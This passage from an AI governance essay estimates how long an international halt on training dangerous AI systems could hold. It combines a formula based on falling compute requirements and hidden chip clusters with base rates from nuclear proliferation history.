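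The second method ignores nuclear weapons. Let F be the computation that a dangerous system needs today, H the largest training run that could go unnoticed, and g the factor by which the requirement falls each year. After t years the requirement is F divided by g^t. The halt becomes unsafe when that equals H, which gives

t = ln(F/H) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Nobody knows F. A convenient guess is about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, which is what a million H100s could do in a year at the speed MIRI assumes and roughly 60 times the largest training runs known by early 2026. With this guess, F/H is a million divided by the number of hidden chips, if they run for a year. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips gives an F/H of 1,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence services could find a cluster of that size.

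| Hidden chips | F/H | Years if g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 62,500 | 27 | 10.1 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 23 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 17 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 11 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

These are the years until a hidden run could be large enough. The run itself would take up to another year.

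Because the formula uses logarithms, each tenfold change in the number of hidden chips changes the answer by a fixed number of years at a given rate. If inspectors find nine-tenths of the hidden chips, they add 2.1 years when the yearly gain is threefold and 5.7 years when it is 1.5-fold. The bottom row uses the 500,000 chips of the hidden project in the Plan A scenario, which would leave a halt almost no margin at any rate in the table.

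By the same arithmetic, fixed limits go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues point out that if the requirement falls threefold a year, the cluster size at which monitoring starts must fall at the same rate. Their limit of 16 chips would have to drop to one chip in about two and a half years. Barnett thinks limits on computing would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip could train a dangerous model. Starting from a requirement of a million chips, reaching that point would take 12.6 years if the requirement fell threefold a year and 34 years if it fell 1.5-fold.

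### Which efficiency gain applies?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. The intervals around the published estimates collected by Epoch AI are much wider, running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. For an F/H of 1,000, they imply 72 years at the lowest rate and about 15 months at the highest.

Some of the highest figures can be set aside. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and GPT-5 achieved similar performance with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. Ho and colleagues use such a case to warn against carelessly estimating the rate from single pairs of models.

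The 60-fold yearly estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is more serious, but it describes followers catching up with a leader, and under a halt no leader would be ahead of the banned level. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how fast a hidden project would progress if it had to go beyond every existing model, though it may suit a project that only has to repeat what a leading company did before the halt.

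Three to six years seems a fair range for a halt that leaves research alone. Cutting the gain from 3-fold to 1.5-fold a year would take a research ban that slowed progress to about 37 per cent of its usual speed (ln(1.5)/ln(3)). This is plausible, given evidence that much of the past gain came from larger training runs. Using the results of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Epoch AI calculated a gain of 2.2-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP, which would give 8.6 years.

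Researchers with a frozen supply of computing might also make only linear gains instead of exponential ones. If they started at the 3.5-fold yearly pace of Whitfill and colleagues, a thousandfold improvement would then take about 800 years. That figure is too speculative to plan on, because it extends a simple assumption over centuries. Linear progress also wouldn't protect against a large hidden stock of chips. A project with 500,000 of them would need only a twofold improvement, which would still take less than a year.

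The formula assumes smooth progress, but real progress sometimes jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. If g were otherwise 3, a similar discovery during a halt would immediately shorten the holding time by 1.8 years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates a 352-fold gain from the same change, and a jump of that size would shorten the holding time by 5.3 years.

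Better chips shorten the time as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that falling hardware prices and better algorithms both reduce the hardware needed for a given capability. Counting only algorithms in g therefore overstates how long a halt would last. If hidden projects could keep buying smuggled new chips, and computing per dollar grew by a factor of 1.5 each year, H would grow by the same factor. The 6.3 years at g = 3 would fall to 4.6, and the 17 years under a research ban (g = 1.5) would fall to 8.5.

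### New chip factories and broken agreements

A state could also end a halt by building its own chip industry outside the monitoring system. Scher and colleagues say that if governments decommissioned all existing AI chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure. Their draft agreement instead keeps the chips and factories running under inspection. To limit the risk, it would require the Executive Council's consent for sales of chipmaking equipment, because a factory can keep producing chips. Members could trade the chips themselves fairly freely, because chips last only a few years. The council could also cap the world's yearly chip production.

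Ten years is a reasonable middle estimate for how long a country would need to build an independent chip supply. China has been trying to replace foreign chipmaking tools for longer than that, but it already has working factories, so a country in its position might need only five more years. Twenty years is a better estimate for a country starting with little.

The agreement could also break down for political reasons. One of Plan A's authors puts the chance of breakdown or serious decay within ten years at about 50 per cent, which is a little under 7 per cent a year if the risk is constant. Barnett lists several ways this could happen. A war between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy on AI impossible, and leaders might be unwilling to punish violations. Power could shift towards states that follow neither country, or the public could come to depend on AI and oppose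 limits on it.

The banned system might follow soon after a halt breaks down, though not immediately. The world had about 21 million H100-equivalents in March 2026. A government that took control of a twentieth of them could do the assumed 3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year.

The delay would be shorter if countries kept building chips during the agreement. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises Plan A for allowing this. Under that plan, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while software stays paused. A training run that would take a year with the computing power of 2030 would take under four days in 2033 and less than an hour in 2040. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI company whose supply of computing keeps growing during a pause, so that it can catch up afterwards. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month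 pause lowers total risk only if it starts within about the first 13 months. A pause makes the company keep its current model for longer, which adds little risk at the start, because the first model is fairly safe, but later adds more risk than the pause saves. Because the banned system could follow a collapse so quickly, the calculation below assumes the halt ends when the agreement does, which may understate the holding time by a year or so.

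### The combined range

For the falling-requirement method, the median holding time is the shortest of three periods: the time until a hidden run is large enough, the time until someone builds an independent chip supply, and the time until the agreement has a 50% chance of having collapsed. The calculation treats the first two as fixed and only the collapse as random.

The nuclear method instead adds yearly rates. Five projects at the later rate have a combined success rate of 9.4 per cent a year. Collapse adds 6.9 per cent, the continuous rate that gives an even chance of collapse over ten years. At the total of 16.4 per cent a year, half of the halts would fail within about four years. This method needs no separate figure for the chip supply, because the recorded durations already include the years states spent getting their material.

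| Assumption | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F/H | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Yearly efficiency gain | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Years to an independent chip supply | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Even chance of collapse within | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| Nuclear rate and number of projects | Early, five | Later, five | Later, one |
| **Median holding time, falling requirement** | 2.6 years | 6.3 years | 20 years |
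| **Median holding time, nuclear record** | 3 years | 4 years | 17 years |

The pessimistic nuclear result uses the recorded durations, because the constant rate would give an impossibly short time. Under these assumptions, a halt holds for about three to 20 years, with a middle value of four to six. A halt could be shorter or longer than this, although the low end already assumes that every input is bad and the high end that every input is good.

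The similar results from the two methods only weakly support either one. Both assume the same chance of collapse, and assuming two nuclear-style projects instead of five would raise the estimate from four years to 6.5.

Changing one input at a time, with the others at their middle values, shows which matters most in the falling-requirement method.

| Input | Change | Median holding time |
| --- | --- | --- |
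| Yearly efficiency gain | From 6 to 1.5 | From 3.9 to 10 years |
| F/H | From 100 to 10,000 | From 4.2 to 8.4 years |
| Years to an independent chip supply | From 5 to 20 | From 5 to 6.3 years |
| Even chance of collapse within | From 5 to 30 years | From 5 to 6.3 years |

The efficiency gain affects the result most. A gain of 1.5 would allow a 17-year halt, but the chip supply and the risk of collapse each limit it to ten years. Slower research would therefore extend the halt past ten years only if the agreement also lasted longer and outsiders took longer to make their own chips.

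F could matter as much as the efficiency gain if the calculation included the full uncertainty about F. Guesses about how much computing superintelligence needs differ by a factor of at least 10,000, which equals at least 8.4 years of threefold yearly gains. Governments can't change F, but they can try to slow research and find hidden chips. Nobody can withdraw a published training method, and Barnett rates the spread of better algorithms as almost impossible to reverse. Barnett rates a state's refusal to accept inspections as reversible, and a government that quits a treaty might rejoin it.

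### Would the methods have worked in 1945 and 1960?

At the end of 1945, a forecaster using the first method would have had one case, the United States, which had succeeded in three years. That is a rate of one success per three programme-years. With the Soviet Union and Britain as likely followers, the formula gives 1.5 years until the next bomb. Using the shortest recorded duration gives three years. The Soviet Union took four years, so the cruder rate formula gave a much too short estimate, and the shortest duration was one year too short.

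For the Soviet bomb, the second method would have given an endless wait, because the amount of fissile material in a bomb was hardly falling (g was about 1, so its logarithm was about zero). The Soviet Union got the bomb anyway by finding uranium and building its own reactors and plants. This took four years from Stalin's order, much less than American experts expected. In November 1945 General Groves thought it could take up to 20 years. As late as July 1948, the CIA thought the most likely date was mid-1953, almost eight years after the order. The equivalent for AI is building an independent chip supply. If today's experts are wrong by the same proportion as the CIA, a chip industry they expect to take ten years would take about five, and the middle result would fall from 6.3 years to five.

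The methods do worse on centrifuges. According to the National Security Archive, Union Carbide's analysts estimated in February 1960 that a small secret plant would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or perhaps thousands for a plant using the older diffusion method. An industrial country could already hide a plant of the necessary size, so F/H was at most 1 and the formula gives zero years. Only the development work remained, which the analysts estimated would take five to eight years, depending on the country.

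The nuclear rate gives an even shorter time. By 1960 four programmes had succeeded, and China and Israel were still working on a bomb, for a total of 26 programme-years. At that rate, five new projects would produce a bomb in about 1.3 years. But Pakistan, the first new country to make weapons-grade uranium with centrifuges, did so in 1983, 23 years after the forecast.

Both methods estimated fairly well how long the work would take, but badly when it would start. Pakistan needed nine years once it began, close to Union Carbide's estimate of eight for a non-industrial country with help and not far from the 6.5 years that the 1960 rate gives for one project. But it began only in 1974, while the calculations assumed that somebody would try at once.

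The first method can allow for this by letting projects start one after another. Hymans's table lists ten programmes that started between 1970 and 2001, about one every three years. If hidden AI projects began at that pace and succeeded at the later nuclear rate, the median halt would last 16 years, compared with 7.3 when five projects start together. If the agreement also had an even chance of collapsing within ten years, the median would fall to less than eight.

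Whether a halt on AI would face the conditions of 1945 or 1960 depends on how many people still want to build the banned system when the halt starts. Stalin gave the order to build a Soviet bomb within weeks of Hiroshima, and several companies and governments are already spending heavily on more capable AI. Some of them would probably be ready to continue in secret on the first day, which favours the shorter estimates. The longer estimates become more believable if the event that brings about the halt also persuades those groups that the danger is real.
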